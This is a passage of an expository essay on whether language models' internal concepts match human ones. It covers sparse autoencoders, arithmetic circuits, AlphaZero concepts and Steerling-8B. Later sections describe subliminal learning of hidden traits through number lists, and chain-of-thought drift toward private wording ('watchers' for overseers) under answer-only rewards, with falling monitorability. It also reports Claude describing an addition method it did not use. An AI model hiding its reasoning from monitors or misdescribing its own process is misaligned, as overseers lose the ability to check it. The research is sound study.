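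Text is already sparse, which is probably why an autoencoder can find features that are easy to label even in a random network. Most words are rare, and even a random network responds to "sparrow" consistently, so an autoencoder can find a feature for the word, and the label "the word sparrow" then scores very well.

To look for other differences between the features, Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, but it stayed low in the random copies. So a good label score isn't evidence of a learned concept. This control does little to weaken the evidence from the eye features,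 though, because there is no reason to expect a random network to represent the word "eye" and a circle in SVG code in the same way.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the model. In one version, the dictionary's directions stayed fixed at random values, while in another, training could adjust them by at most about 37 degrees. Here are the main results for these partly random autoencoders and ordinary ones.

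| Test | Ordinary | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| finding known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| making targeted changes to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Some weights in the partly random autoencoders were still free to learn, and a direction that moves 37 degrees can pick up a good deal of learned structure. But if the standard tests barely distinguish these autoencoders from fully trained ones, passing those tests can't show that an autoencoder has found the model's own parts.

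The same paper tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features were known. The activations had 100 dimensions and contained 3,200 features, about 20 of them active at a time, and each dictionary had exactly as many entries as there were features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four autoencoder designs reconstructed about 71% of the variance. Yet three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%, nearly all of them common ones. If language models are similar, a dictionary may reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss most of the rarer concepts.

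### Different runs and different sizes

Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values, and the autoencoders learned different features. Shani's *From Found to Designed* (2026) cites this result and a 2026 paper by Gerasimov and colleagues, which found that recurring features are concentrated among a fairly small set that matters most to how the model works.

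Two dictionaries may differ because each contains only a sample of the model's features. If a model had a million features and each dictionary held a random 100,000 of them, two dictionaries would share only 10% of their features even if every one was real. But sampling can't be the whole explanation, because the autoencoders in the artificial test had room for every true feature and still missed most of them. Different runs may also find the same information but divide it differently, just as one network could store "fruit" and "round" while another stored their sum and difference. In that case the information would be real, but the individual features would partly be products of the method.

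The size of the dictionary is a related problem. A small dictionary might have a single feature for birds, while a larger one has separate features for songbirds, seabirds and birds on coats of arms. Leask and colleagues (2025) argue that no single size is correct. They also found that features in large dictionaries often break down into simpler ones. For example, a feature for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

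Defenders of the idea that features are human-like can fairly reply that human concepts work in much the same way. A wren is also a songbird and a bird, and none of these is the one correct size for a concept. But accepting this reply means giving up on a definitive list of the concepts in a model. It also means that a count such as Anthropic's 30 million features depends partly on how large a dictionary the researchers chose.

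Sparse autoencoders also leave some activity unexplained. Korznikov's ordinary autoencoders missed about 15% of the variance, and that part could contain something important. The word directions in Gurnee's study never accounted for more than 10% of an activation's variance, yet suppressing them badly impaired the model's multi-step reasoning.

### Does steering answer the objections?

The main reply to all of these controls is that features affect the model's output in the ways their labels predict. When researchers turn up the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model produces text about the bridge, and a label that fit only by chance wouldn't explain that. If a feature has its predicted effect, it may not matter much that a second autoencoder would have missed it.

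Korznikov's results weaken this reply, because the partly random dictionaries were just as good at changing the model's output. Geometry helps explain this, since a push along a direction 37 degrees away from one the model uses still moves about 80% as far along the model's direction (cos 37° ≈ 0.8) and so has much of the same effect. Successful steering therefore shows that a feature is close to something the model uses, but not that the two match exactly or that the feature's label correctly describes what the model uses.

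Steering is more convincing when the predicted effect is specific and researchers compare it with a good alternative. Amplifying a bridge feature might simply make words about bridges more likely, whereas exchanging "spider" for "ant" has to produce a 6, which neither word mentions. The word directions also avoid the problems of random starts and dictionary size, because researchers calculate them from the model's own weights and a set of prompts. But they are tied to single tokens, and 30% of the swaps failed even on the better models. Gurnee and colleagues think some of their failures occurred because the model's version of a concept didn't match any single token.

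### Do the parts combine as human concepts do?

In July 2026, Shani objected on different grounds that even if the features are real, they may not be concepts in the psychologist's sense. Human concepts form hierarchies, so someone who learns that a wren is a bird can infer that it lays eggs. They also combine, so people can understand "a wren-sized piano" without having come across one, and they are fairly stable across people. According to Shani, nothing in a language model's architecture requires its features to have any of these properties. She therefore wants researchers to design models with explicit concepts instead of searching for concepts after training.

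*From Found to Designed* is a position paper and reports no experiments. Its main evidence on stability is Paulo and Belrose's finding that autoencoder features often don't recur when the autoencoder is retrained. The language model and its concepts stayed the same, so this result shows that the method is unstable. Training can also produce structure that the architecture doesn't require. For example, models acquire grammar without built-in rules for it.

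On composition, Shani cites a 2023 study by Dziri and colleagues in which models did worse on problems that combined more steps, and often relied on memorised patterns. This is evidence about behaviour, and the models are now old. Gurnee's team tested composition more directly by using one concept in several tasks. They swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answer for China each time. This is a simple form of composition, because the same part works as an input to different operations. But across countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best, and number words did poorly.

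The evidence on hierarchy is weaker. When a model read a list of animals, the lens soon showed many animal words, including some that hadn't yet appeared in the list. The animal words disappeared within a few words once the list switched to colours. So the model represents something like the category, but that representation could be a loose cluster of related words. The result doesn't show that the model treats a shark as a kind of animal and uses what it represents about animals to draw conclusions about sharks.

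The tools may also hide composition. As the red car example shows, a sparse autoencoder can merge two parts that the model keeps separate, and the breakdown of the Einstein feature suggests that this happens in practice. The lens, by contrast, lists active words separately without showing how they fit together. A list containing "dog", "man" and "bite" would be the same whether the dog or the man did the biting. Failing to find structured concepts with these methods is therefore only weak evidence that the model has none.

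Human concepts aren't perfectly compositional either. Many people would call a guppy a typical pet fish, although it is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish. Shani is right that nobody has shown the features found so far to combine as systematically as human concepts do. This gap matters most for strength 4. Her argument is weaker against strength 3, since a model could have a separate part for "bird" and still be bad at combining it with other parts.

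Designing concepts into a model wouldn't settle whether its parts correspond to human concepts, as Shani acknowledges. Developers could train a model to treat different wordings of an idea as the same target, or give it units that stand for named concepts. But these units might still interact through learned associations rather than general rules, and a fixed list of concepts could prevent the model from learning useful distinctions. Researchers would also have to check that a unit labelled "bird" functions as a concept of birds, probably by changing it and seeing what happens.

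## What do models use that people have no words for?

Someone who designs a "bird" unit into a model must already have the concept of a bird. Much of the research on existing models has the same limit, because researchers look for concepts they already have words for, such as "spider" and "Spanish". If a model also uses concepts that nobody has named, this research will mostly miss them.

### Looking for frobnoloids

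A commenter on *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, a March 2024 post, coined the word "frobnoloid" for a hypothetical kind of thing that people have no standard term for, but that language models identify because it helps them predict text. Researchers have looked for the circuit that identifies the indirect object of a sentence, which lets a model finish "John gave a drink to" with "Mary" if both names came up earlier. They don't look for the frobnoloid circuit because they don't know there is anything to look for.

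This problem may also affect work with sparse autoencoders, even though they don't start from a list of concepts, because researchers are mainly interested in the features they can interpret. The commenter suspects that "interpretable" largely means "already on people's map of the world". A feature with a clear but weird pattern counts as less interpretable. When a model's computation doesn't break down into familiar parts, researchers are tempted to blame their tools or to call the model bizarre or unsystematic.

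An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a dictionary has 100 features, and people have concepts for 40 of them. Labelling works for 36 of those 40 but only 6 of the other 60. Then 36 of the 42 features with good labels (86%) are familiar, compared with 40% of the whole dictionary. The 58 features without good labels wouldn't show that the model has concepts people lack, since some of them could be noise or products of the method. The activity that sparse autoencoders leave unexplained wouldn't show this either, for the same reason.

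The commenter expects that language models do better than earlier AI because they divide up language and the world in a richer way than people do, but the comment gives no example of a real frobnoloid. People have no common word for the cool side of a pillow, but they know what it is as soon as someone describes it. A model's unnamed concepts might be like that, or it might be that no description could convey them.

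### How alien could the concepts be?

*AGI Ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. In it, he claims that an AI's thoughts are not made of the concepts people use and are "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He treats this as a separate problem from the difficulty of reading a network's numbers. He thinks that even if people could see past the numbers of a model like GPT-3, what they found would very likely not translate into anything they could follow.

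He offers no experiment for this. The successful swap of "spider" for "ant" also counts against the broadest version of it, because some of what is inside a model translates into human terms. The previous item on his list contains a better argument. Words record only the surface of human thought, and what happens underneath is not in any dataset, so a model can't learn it by imitation. It has to find its own way to predict the words, which may differ from how people produce them. That would make its methods unfamiliar even if many of the things it represents have ordinary names.

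*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives a less sweeping answer, which depends on the kind of concept. Once a system can reliably pick out dogs, there may be no better way to do it than to use the features people use, so its concept of a dog should stay familiar. Theoretical concepts are more likely to change. People today have concepts in fundamental physics that the ancient Greeks lacked, but much the same concept of a dog, and an AI that does science could replace today's theoretical concepts in turn. The essay also describes specialised concepts, which people invent for a purpose. Nobody would think of a pawn without chess, and a system with other purposes might invent concepts that people have never needed.

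Predicting text is an unusual purpose, so a language model might have specialised concepts even for subjects that people know well. Arithmetic is the best-studied example.

### How a language model adds two numbers

To add 36 and 59 on paper, most people add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1. They then add 1, 3 and 5 to get 9 tens, so the answer is 95.

Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it answers without writing out any steps. They broke its activity into features and worked out which features influenced which. They found two paths running in parallel. In one, features for adding something near 57 led to a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and then to one for a sum near 92. In the other, a feature for a number ending in 9 led to a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9, and then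 to one for a sum ending in 5. Together, these results point to 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

The rough path doesn't need to be very accurate, because numbers that end in 5 are ten apart. But if it had arrived at 89, the nearest such number would have been 85, and the answer would have been ten too low. A person who forgets to carry the 1 also gets 85, so researchers can't always tell from a wrong answer which method produced it.

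The paths the researchers traced don't include a carried 1. Yet when they asked the model how it had got 95, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the model's activity in this conversation too, and found the same features as before. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe addition by imitating the descriptions in its training text, and separately learned to do it, so the description doesn't have to match what the model does.

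The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 may be the closest thing to a real frobnoloid. It also responds to text that isn't obviously about addition. In a table of astronomical observations, it responds where a measurement starts at minute 6 and the earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicts that this one will end at minute 45. It also responds to a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of volume 36, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model instead predicted 1998, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9.

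People have no word for "a place where something ending in 6 needs adding to something ending in 9", and they would be unlikely to group astronomical tables with bibliographies, but they can understand the category from one sentence. The feature also depends on earlier steps, in which the model must recognise that a citation calls for addition and find the two numbers. The researchers have not explained how it does this across so many kinds of text.

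### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters represent numbers. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

They gave GPT-J one number at a time and looked for patterns in its activations. One part of the activation increased steadily with the number, like a position on a ruler. Other parts went up and down in waves that repeated every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. A wave of this kind has a cosine and a sine, which together give a position on a circle. A ruler combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole pattern a generalised helix:

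helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

Here, a is the number, T is the number of steps in a full circle, and C is a table of weights the researchers fitted to the model's activations. This describes each number with nine quantities, one for the ruler and two for each of the four circles.

Circles are convenient for addition because you can add two numbers by adding their angles, as when you work out what time it will be nine hours after six o'clock. For 36 + 59, the four circles give these results.

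| Steps in the circle | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total, without full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | the sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | the sum is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | the sum ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | the last two digits are 95 |

The hundred-step circle isn't enough on its own. Its steps are only 3.6° apart, compared with 36° on the ten-step circle, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. It also puts 95 and 195 at the same point, while the ruler puts them at different points. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use circles for accuracy. Their preliminary results suggest that GPT-J would make considerably more mistakes if it added along the ruler alone, because its ruler is noisy.

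GPT-J's attention heads, which move information between tokens, copy the helices for the two numbers to the end of the problem, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

To test whether the model uses the helix, the researchers gave it a problem such as 20 + 59 and replaced its activation for 20 with the helix for 36. They then measured how much this raised the model's score for 95, the answer to 36 + 59. At the best layer, the helix had 86% of the effect of inserting the real activation for 36. The nine directions along which the activations vary most, which don't assume circles, had 74%, and a curve without circles had 37%. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the method doesn't find a helix in arbitrary data.

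The evidence is weaker for other tasks. When the models had to multiply a number by 1.5, the helix had 66% of the effect of the real activation, compared with 85% for the nine general directions. So models probably use more than a helix to represent numbers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also don't know exactly how GPT-J combines two helices into one. The activations contain the cosines and sines of angles rather than the angles themselves, so the model can't simply add the angles. It could use the rule from school trigonometry, cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, but they couldn't find this calculation in the model. Beckmann and Queloz describe the small network that learned clock arithmetic as using rules of this kind on several circles at once, each turning at a different speed.

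### Algorithm or bag of tricks?

Researchers disagree about whether any of this amounts to a method. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) contrasts studies that find an algorithm, such as the helix account, with researchers who think that right answers come from a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules of thumb that each apply to some problems.

The two descriptions may partly overlap. A neuron that detects one position on the ten-step circle responds to all numbers with the same last digit, and someone who studied that neuron alone would probably call it a rule of thumb. Claude's paths for rough size and last digit also resemble the ruler and the ten-step circle, although the studies used different models and tools. If the frobnoloid comment is right, researchers will describe a method as a heap of heuristics when its parts are unfamiliar, but a model could also really have a heap of heuristics.

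Some models also seem to add in a way that is closer to what children learn at school. *Addition in Four Movements* cites two studies from 2024 of models with about 7 billion parameters. One found attention heads that pass carries along, and the other found that models add the columns and handle carries in different layers. According to *Close enough?* (2026), researchers have found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that read a three-digit number as a single token. It also describes an account by Wen and colleagues of why models make mistakes when adding very long numbers, such as ten-digit ones. In this account, noise sometimes pushes the model's internal signal for the carry over the boundary between two digits, which makes the answer wrong by one.

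How a model's tokenizer splits numbers affects which methods the model can use to add them. GPT-J takes 36 as one token, so it can represent the whole number as a point on each circle. Gemma-2-9B takes 3 and 6 as separate tokens and needs some way to combine them first. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore don't claim that every model adds the way GPT-J does, and they allow that even GPT-J may combine several methods.

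### Which strength of the inheritance claim fails?

These models mostly add correctly, which is strength 1 of the inheritance claim. Strength 3 also holds up fairly well, since Claude has a part that stands for a sum ending in 5, a concept people have too. Strength 4 is the problem, because it requires the model to compute with its concepts as people do. Claude can describe carrying correctly, but the researchers found no sign that it carried anything when it added 36 and 59. This is similar to Yudkowsky's actress, who knows what someone else believes without believing it herself.

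Even here, the failure is only partial. People don't always use the school method in their heads, and someone might well estimate that 36 + 59 is a bit over 90 and then work out the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that ordinary decimal digits are a kind of generalised helix. The units digit repeats every ten numbers and the tens digit every hundred, so two of GPT-J's four circles match the columns that people write. People's accounts of how they add may also be no more reliable than Claude's, since people can't observe their own neurons.

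Models therefore do arithmetic with unfamiliar methods made of fairly familiar parts. This doesn't support the view that models' concepts are beyond human understanding, because researchers worked out the methods using mathematics about two centuries old. But that is partly a selection effect, since researchers would have had much less to publish about any methods that nobody could follow.

### Teaching people a machine's concepts

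Chess provides a more direct test of whether people can learn concepts that originated in a machine. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that chess players don't have, then tried to teach those concepts to grandmasters.

They took positions in which AlphaZero preferred one line of play to another, and searched its activations for a direction that was consistently stronger for the preferred line and involved as few neurons as possible. They then applied two filters to the resulting concepts. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and checked whether that version chose the right moves in new positions. To test whether a concept was new, they compared AlphaZero's games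 with games by strong human players, and kept concepts that were easier to build from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in the human games.

Four top grandmasters tried to solve a set of chess positions, studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. Nobody gave them names or definitions for the concepts, so they had to learn from examples.

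Four people is a very small sample, and some of the improvement could have come from getting used to the kind of position used in the study. The study also can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the researchers had already removed those that a weaker version of the program couldn't learn. But it is fairly good evidence that a network can have useful concepts that even experts lack, and that people can learn at least some of them.

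AlphaZero never saw human text, so it is not a counterexample to the inheritance claim. It shows what can happen when a network learns a subject without human examples and becomes better at it than people. Language models are first trained on human writing, so they are much more likely to use human concepts, but Claude's feature for 6 and 9 suggests that they also form some of their own.

### New words for a model's concepts

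If people can learn a machine's concepts, they may also want words for them. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed creating such words in a 2025 position paper, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They argue that people and models have different concepts, so understanding a model is partly a problem of communication, and that new words could help people teach models human concepts and learn the models' concepts. A good new word should be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative.

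Researchers added an invented word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that represents it. Because the model's other parameters stayed fixed, it could only connect the word to something it could already do. One invented word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied.

Both of these are human concepts that already have names, so the experiment shows that people can use a new word to tell a model what they want, but not that a new word can help people understand a concept the model uses. Hewitt and colleagues came closer to showing that in a follow-up study later in 2025, when they asked models to explain the invented words. Some of the explanations contained what the researchers call machine-only synonyms, which are ordinary words that seem to people unrelated to the concept but affect the model's answers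 in much the same way as the invented word.

A word is also not much use without an understanding of what it stands for. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives the example of a modern physicist who arrives in the year 500 with electronics and has to explain how they work. Teaching people the word "transistor" would do little to help them understand. But number words do seem to help people learn exact quantities. Nobody has tested whether a new word would also help people learn a concept that came from a language model.

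### Information in text that readers can't see

A text can also affect a model trained on it through something a reader would miss. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any answer that contained anything else, then trained a second copy of the original model on the lists. Asked for its favourite animal, the second copy chose the owl about 60% of the time, up from about 12% before the training.

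The lists are readable, but a person who studied them would find nothing about owls. This weakens the idea that people can tell what a model will learn from text by reading it, and that idea is one reason to expect language models to be easy to understand.

The owl result is weaker evidence for alien concepts, because the effect mostly disappeared when the two models were of different kinds. If the numbers had contained a general code for "owl", other models should have been able to learn it too. Cloud and colleagues explain the effect by the models' shared starting point. Being told to love owls slightly changes which numbers a model writes, and a copy that learns to write the same numbers ends up with similar internal changes, including the ones related to owls. When the researchers put the lists of numbers in the model's prompt instead of training on them, the model didn't develop a preference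 for owls.

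## Do larger and further-trained models stay close to human concepts?

The inheritance argument is strongest for a model trained only to predict human-written text, because representing people's concepts helps it predict their words. Lupyan and colleagues and *Language and Thought* (2025) both suggest that language itself may encode many abstractions. *Language and Thought* adds that people doubtless learn some of them, such as objects and causes, without language.

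Developers have since made models much larger and added other kinds of training. A larger model can learn regularities that people never notice. Instruction tuning probably brings models closer to human concepts, since its examples reflect what people want from an answer, and in the comparison of 77 models it was associated with closer agreement with people. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards a model when software confirms that its maths answer is right or that its program passes a set of tests. The reward doesn't depend on whether a person would have solved the problem the same way.

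Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. The new model learns to predict the older model's text, so it gets human concepts from that text only to the extent that the older model had them. If the older model rewrote articles about birds and never distinguished rooks from crows, the new one couldn't learn the difference from those articles. It might also pick up something no reader would notice in the text, like the preference for owls.

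### Olah's curve

Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* describes a curve Olah used to picture how easy models would be to interpret as they grew stronger. Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, stresses that the post is his own interpretation of Olah's views.

The curve starts high because very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. It then falls because somewhat stronger models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. A weak image network, for instance, might respond to a mixture of sky, twigs and brown patches instead of to birds. With more capacity, the concepts become crisp and the curve rises again. Olah had found the image network InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expected the rise to continue up to about human-level performance, after which the concepts would stay crisp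 but become alien, and the curve would fall again. Hubinger thinks this last decline depends on who is interpreting the model, and that overseers with AI assistance might not experience it.

Neel Nanda doubts that the confused stage exists in language. In an exchange quoted in *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, he points out that tiny image models are very hard to interpret, while one-layer language models are fairly easy, and easier than large ones. The post's author replies that one-layer models may belong to the easy first stage, with today's large models still in the valley. That could be right, but it makes the curve hard to test, because nobody has said how to tell where a given model sits on it. The author also notes that GPT-3 was superhuman in some respects, so a model may not have a single position on the curve.

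In the discussion, Olah asked people not to take the graph too seriously. He had drawn it for a talk in about 2017 as a vague intuition, based on unsystematic observations of image networks. He also listed rival explanations. Small networks may overfit (learn the quirks of their training examples), later networks may have less superposition, or the pattern may be peculiar to vision. He thinks superposition is the main reason language models are hard to interpret. If superposition also explains the valley, a model there may have a clear concept of a bird that is just hard to separate from other concepts, whereas on the original explanation it has no clear concept to find.

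A commenter suggests that Nanda and Olah could both be right if they are measuring different things. For example, if researchers understand 9 of a tiny model's 10 abilities and 200 of a large model's 1,000, they understand more abilities in the large model but a smaller share of them (20% rather than 90%).

Measurements on recent models cover only part of the curve. Swaps such as "spider" for "ant" worked more often on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 than on the smaller Haiku 4.5, as one would expect if concepts get crisper with size. In Fedzechkina's comparison, agreement with people about which words are similar also rose with size, though it soon levelled off. The alien stage is harder to test for because that requires a task at which models have surpassed people, such as predicting the next word, and a record of how human-like the models were before and after they did.

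### Similarity to the brain during training

In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) compared eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with the brain's language network. They tested each model at 34 points in training, from the untrained network to about 300 billion tokens. The language network is a set of regions, mostly on the left side of the brain, that respond much more to sentences than to lists of non-words, and hardly at all to arithmetic or music.

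As in other brain studies, they predicted brain activity with weighted sums of a model's activations. They tested the predictions on entirely new stories or topics. In one dataset, holding out whole topics halved the scores of trained models. They then divided each score by an estimate of how well one person's brain activity can be predicted from other people's.

Similarity to the brain stayed at the level of an untrained network for about the first 128 million tokens of training. It then rose sharply, peaked at around 8 billion tokens and stayed roughly level for the rest of training. In the stricter test, untrained networks still scored about half as high as trained ones. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how the architecture combines information from several words, so a good part of a brain score does not depend on learned concepts.

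Models' brain similarity rose along with their formal competence, the ability to follow the rules of a language. The researchers tested this ability with thousands of pairs of sentences that differ in one detail. Scores on tests of world knowledge, social reasoning and common sense tracked brain similarity less closely and kept improving after it had levelled off.

The researchers also correlated the models' loss on each word with the time 180 people spent reading it, since people slow down at words that are hard to process. This match declined as models became better than people at predicting text. In the larger models, brain similarity and the match to reading times were negatively correlated late in training.

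The decline is evidence that further training can make a model less human-like, but it concerns which words are hard to predict. A model could have an ordinary concept of a heron and still predict a rare place name in a sentence about one better than a person would. The plateau is also ambiguous because the language network seems to deal mainly with language and much less with reasoning. A model's other concepts could therefore move closer to people's or further away without affecting the score. AlKhamissi told the magazine Foom that models' similarity to the brain is "also getting better—probably", but said researchers aren't completely sure.

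Other work supports the link with grammar. The brain recordings in AlKhamissi's study all came from experiments in English, but *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) also used recordings in French and Chinese. Over training, a model called OLMo-2 7B became better at predicting activity in one half of the brain than the other, and this asymmetry developed along with the model's grammar, not its arithmetic. In French and Chinese, which made up little of its training text, the asymmetry and the grammar both developed later. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained models to lose their similarity to brain recordings while keeping their ability to predict text. These models did worse on linguistic tasks than control models that kept the similarity.

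AlKhamissi and colleagues found that model size did not reliably predict brain similarity once they used the same number of units from every model. *Large Language Models and Cognitive Science* (2024), a review, cites findings that model size, the amount of training data and alignment training all affect this similarity. Part of this disagreement may come from the method, because a larger model supplies more numbers for the weighted sum. The Pythia models also had no instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, so we can't infer the effects of either from their plateau.

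### Rewarding the answer

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes while working towards an answer. Before reinforcement learning, this text resembles human reasoning because the model learned from examples of people writing out their reasoning. If developers then reward only the final answer, a correct answer gets the same reward whether the chain of thought is in plain English or private shorthand.

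Developers can add a penalty for departing from the original model's choice of words. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the original model writes a text y, R(y) the reward for that text, and β the strength of the penalty. The ideal result of the training is a model with probabilities

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If two texts earn the same reward, their relative probabilities don't change, so English that was a thousand times likelier than shorthand stays a thousand times likelier. But a small difference in reward can overturn this. Suppose β is 0.01, and the shorthand earns 1 while the English earns 0.9 because the developers deduct something for length. The shorthand gains by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000, and ends up 22 times likelier than the English. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective favours English at all.

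Some models show signs of such drift. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that chains of thought from OpenAI's reasoning models had moved away from ordinary English. The models used words such as "disclaim" and "watchers" in unusual senses. "Watchers" seemed to mean whoever might be overseeing the model.

Drift in a model's wording is only weak evidence of drift in its concepts. A model that calls an overseer a "watcher" is still using a human concept, just as a doctor who writes "SOB" still means shortness of breath. A model can also use familiar words for a process they don't fit, as when Claude described carrying the 1 in plain English after adding by another method. Odd wording would be stronger evidence if it grouped cases that people keep apart, and if replacing it with the nearest English words made the model's answers worse.

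In September 2026, OpenAI said that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra had decreased. Monitorability is how well someone can tell what a model is doing from its chain of thought. It can fall because the wording gets stranger, but also because the chains get shorter or leave out steps, so the reported decrease doesn't imply that Astra's concepts have become less human.

### Reasoning without words

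A chain of thought still consists of tokens, even when its wording is odd. To write each token, a model reduces thousands of numbers in its last layer to a single choice from its vocabulary, and only that choice goes back into the first layer. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. By comparison, 4,096 activations stored at 16 bits each take up 65,536 bits, though a network could probably use only part of that capacity reliably.

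Researchers have built experimental models that feed the last layer's activations back in as input instead of a token. This could make reasoning more efficient, but it removes one pressure to reason in human terms. A model that reads back its own tokens has to be able to use them, and it learned what they mean largely from human text. An activation only has to help with the steps that follow, so if the reward depends only on the final answer, training can give it any form that works, including mixtures like "about a bird or in the past tense, but not both".

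Other pressures toward human concepts would remain, because a model that began by predicting human text would still have the concepts it learned from that text and would have to put its final answer into words. Ordinary models already take some reasoning steps without writing them down, and these steps can correspond closely to words, as "spider" did in the question about legs. But Claude learned to take such steps largely from text. Long training on silent reasoning, with rewards only for right answers, might produce quite different steps.

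### Building human concepts in

Developers can also push models towards human concepts on purpose. Guide Labs, an AI company, built 33,732 labelled concepts into Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model and reports the company's own tests of it.

The researchers made the list of concepts by having a language model tag 44 million short passages, then using software to group the roughly 500 million tags. Nearly all the labels are topics, and most of the rest are about tone or demographic groups. Another model then labelled the training text. About 40% of that text was itself machine-written, in the form of questions and answers based on web pages.

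A language model also named the concepts, so people might not have recognised them. To test this, nine people looked at the words most typical of each of 100 concepts and tried to name the concept. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and called 17% incoherent or noisy. Eight people then rated candidate names for 34 of the concepts on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing where the names came from. The library's names averaged 3.98, names written by people 3.50, and names of related but wrong concepts 2.72 or less. People seem to recognise many of the concepts, although the 34 rated are a tiny sample.

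Steerling has an extra step between its last layer and its output, which splits the final activation h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for the labelled concepts, u is a weighted sum of directions for about 100,000 unlabelled concepts that the model discovers itself, and ε is the remainder. The model scores tokens by taking weighted sums of h, so researchers can calculate exactly how much each concept adds to each token's score. Training pushes the model to predict text, detect the labelled concepts, leave little in ε, and keep k and u from carrying the same information. Because the developers choose which concepts get their own directions, this design settles the xor problem, at least at the output.

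The researchers also trained smaller models with this extra step, using amounts of compute that spanned three orders of magnitude. Four measures of interpretability all improved with compute, both for models like Steerling, which fill in hidden words a block at a time, and for ordinary next-token predictors. They used the smaller models to predict Steerling's results in two ways, one based on total compute and the other on the numbers of parameters and training tokens.

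| Measure | Steerling-8B | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| error in detecting labelled concepts (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| overlap between labelled and unlabelled parts (lower is better) | 1.55 | 2.16 | 0.62 |
| share of the output that comes from concepts | 0.876 | 0.915 | 0.844 |
| match between labels and the words they promote (1 to 5) | 3.77 | 3.87 | 3.97 |

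Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the overlap was better than predicted, but this is true only of the prediction from compute. The overlap was worse than the other method predicted, at more than twice the predicted value, and that method had fitted the small models better. The post also reports that increasing model size mainly improves detection and separation, perhaps because larger models have more room for concepts, while more data mainly improves the match with human labels.

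The detection error is less impressive than it looks, because nearly all of the 33,732 labels are absent from any given passage. Passages in the labelling model's tests received about eight labels each, so giving every label the same small probability would already produce an error of about 0.0023. The share of 0.876 includes the unlabelled concepts, so it doesn't measure how much comes from the human ones alone. For example, if the labelled part contributed 1 unit to a score, the unlabelled part 7 and the remainder 1, the share would be 8/9, or 0.89. The rating of 3.77 came from a language model, which compared each label with the tokens that the label's direction promotes most.

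More training didn't always bring the model closer to human labels. During the main run of 1.2 trillion tokens, the match with the labels peaked near 4 in the first third and then slipped. The overlap between the labelled and unlabelled parts rose sharply in the last third, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to their training schedule. By then, the schedule hid most of the words in each passage and relied more on the model's own predictions of which concepts were present.

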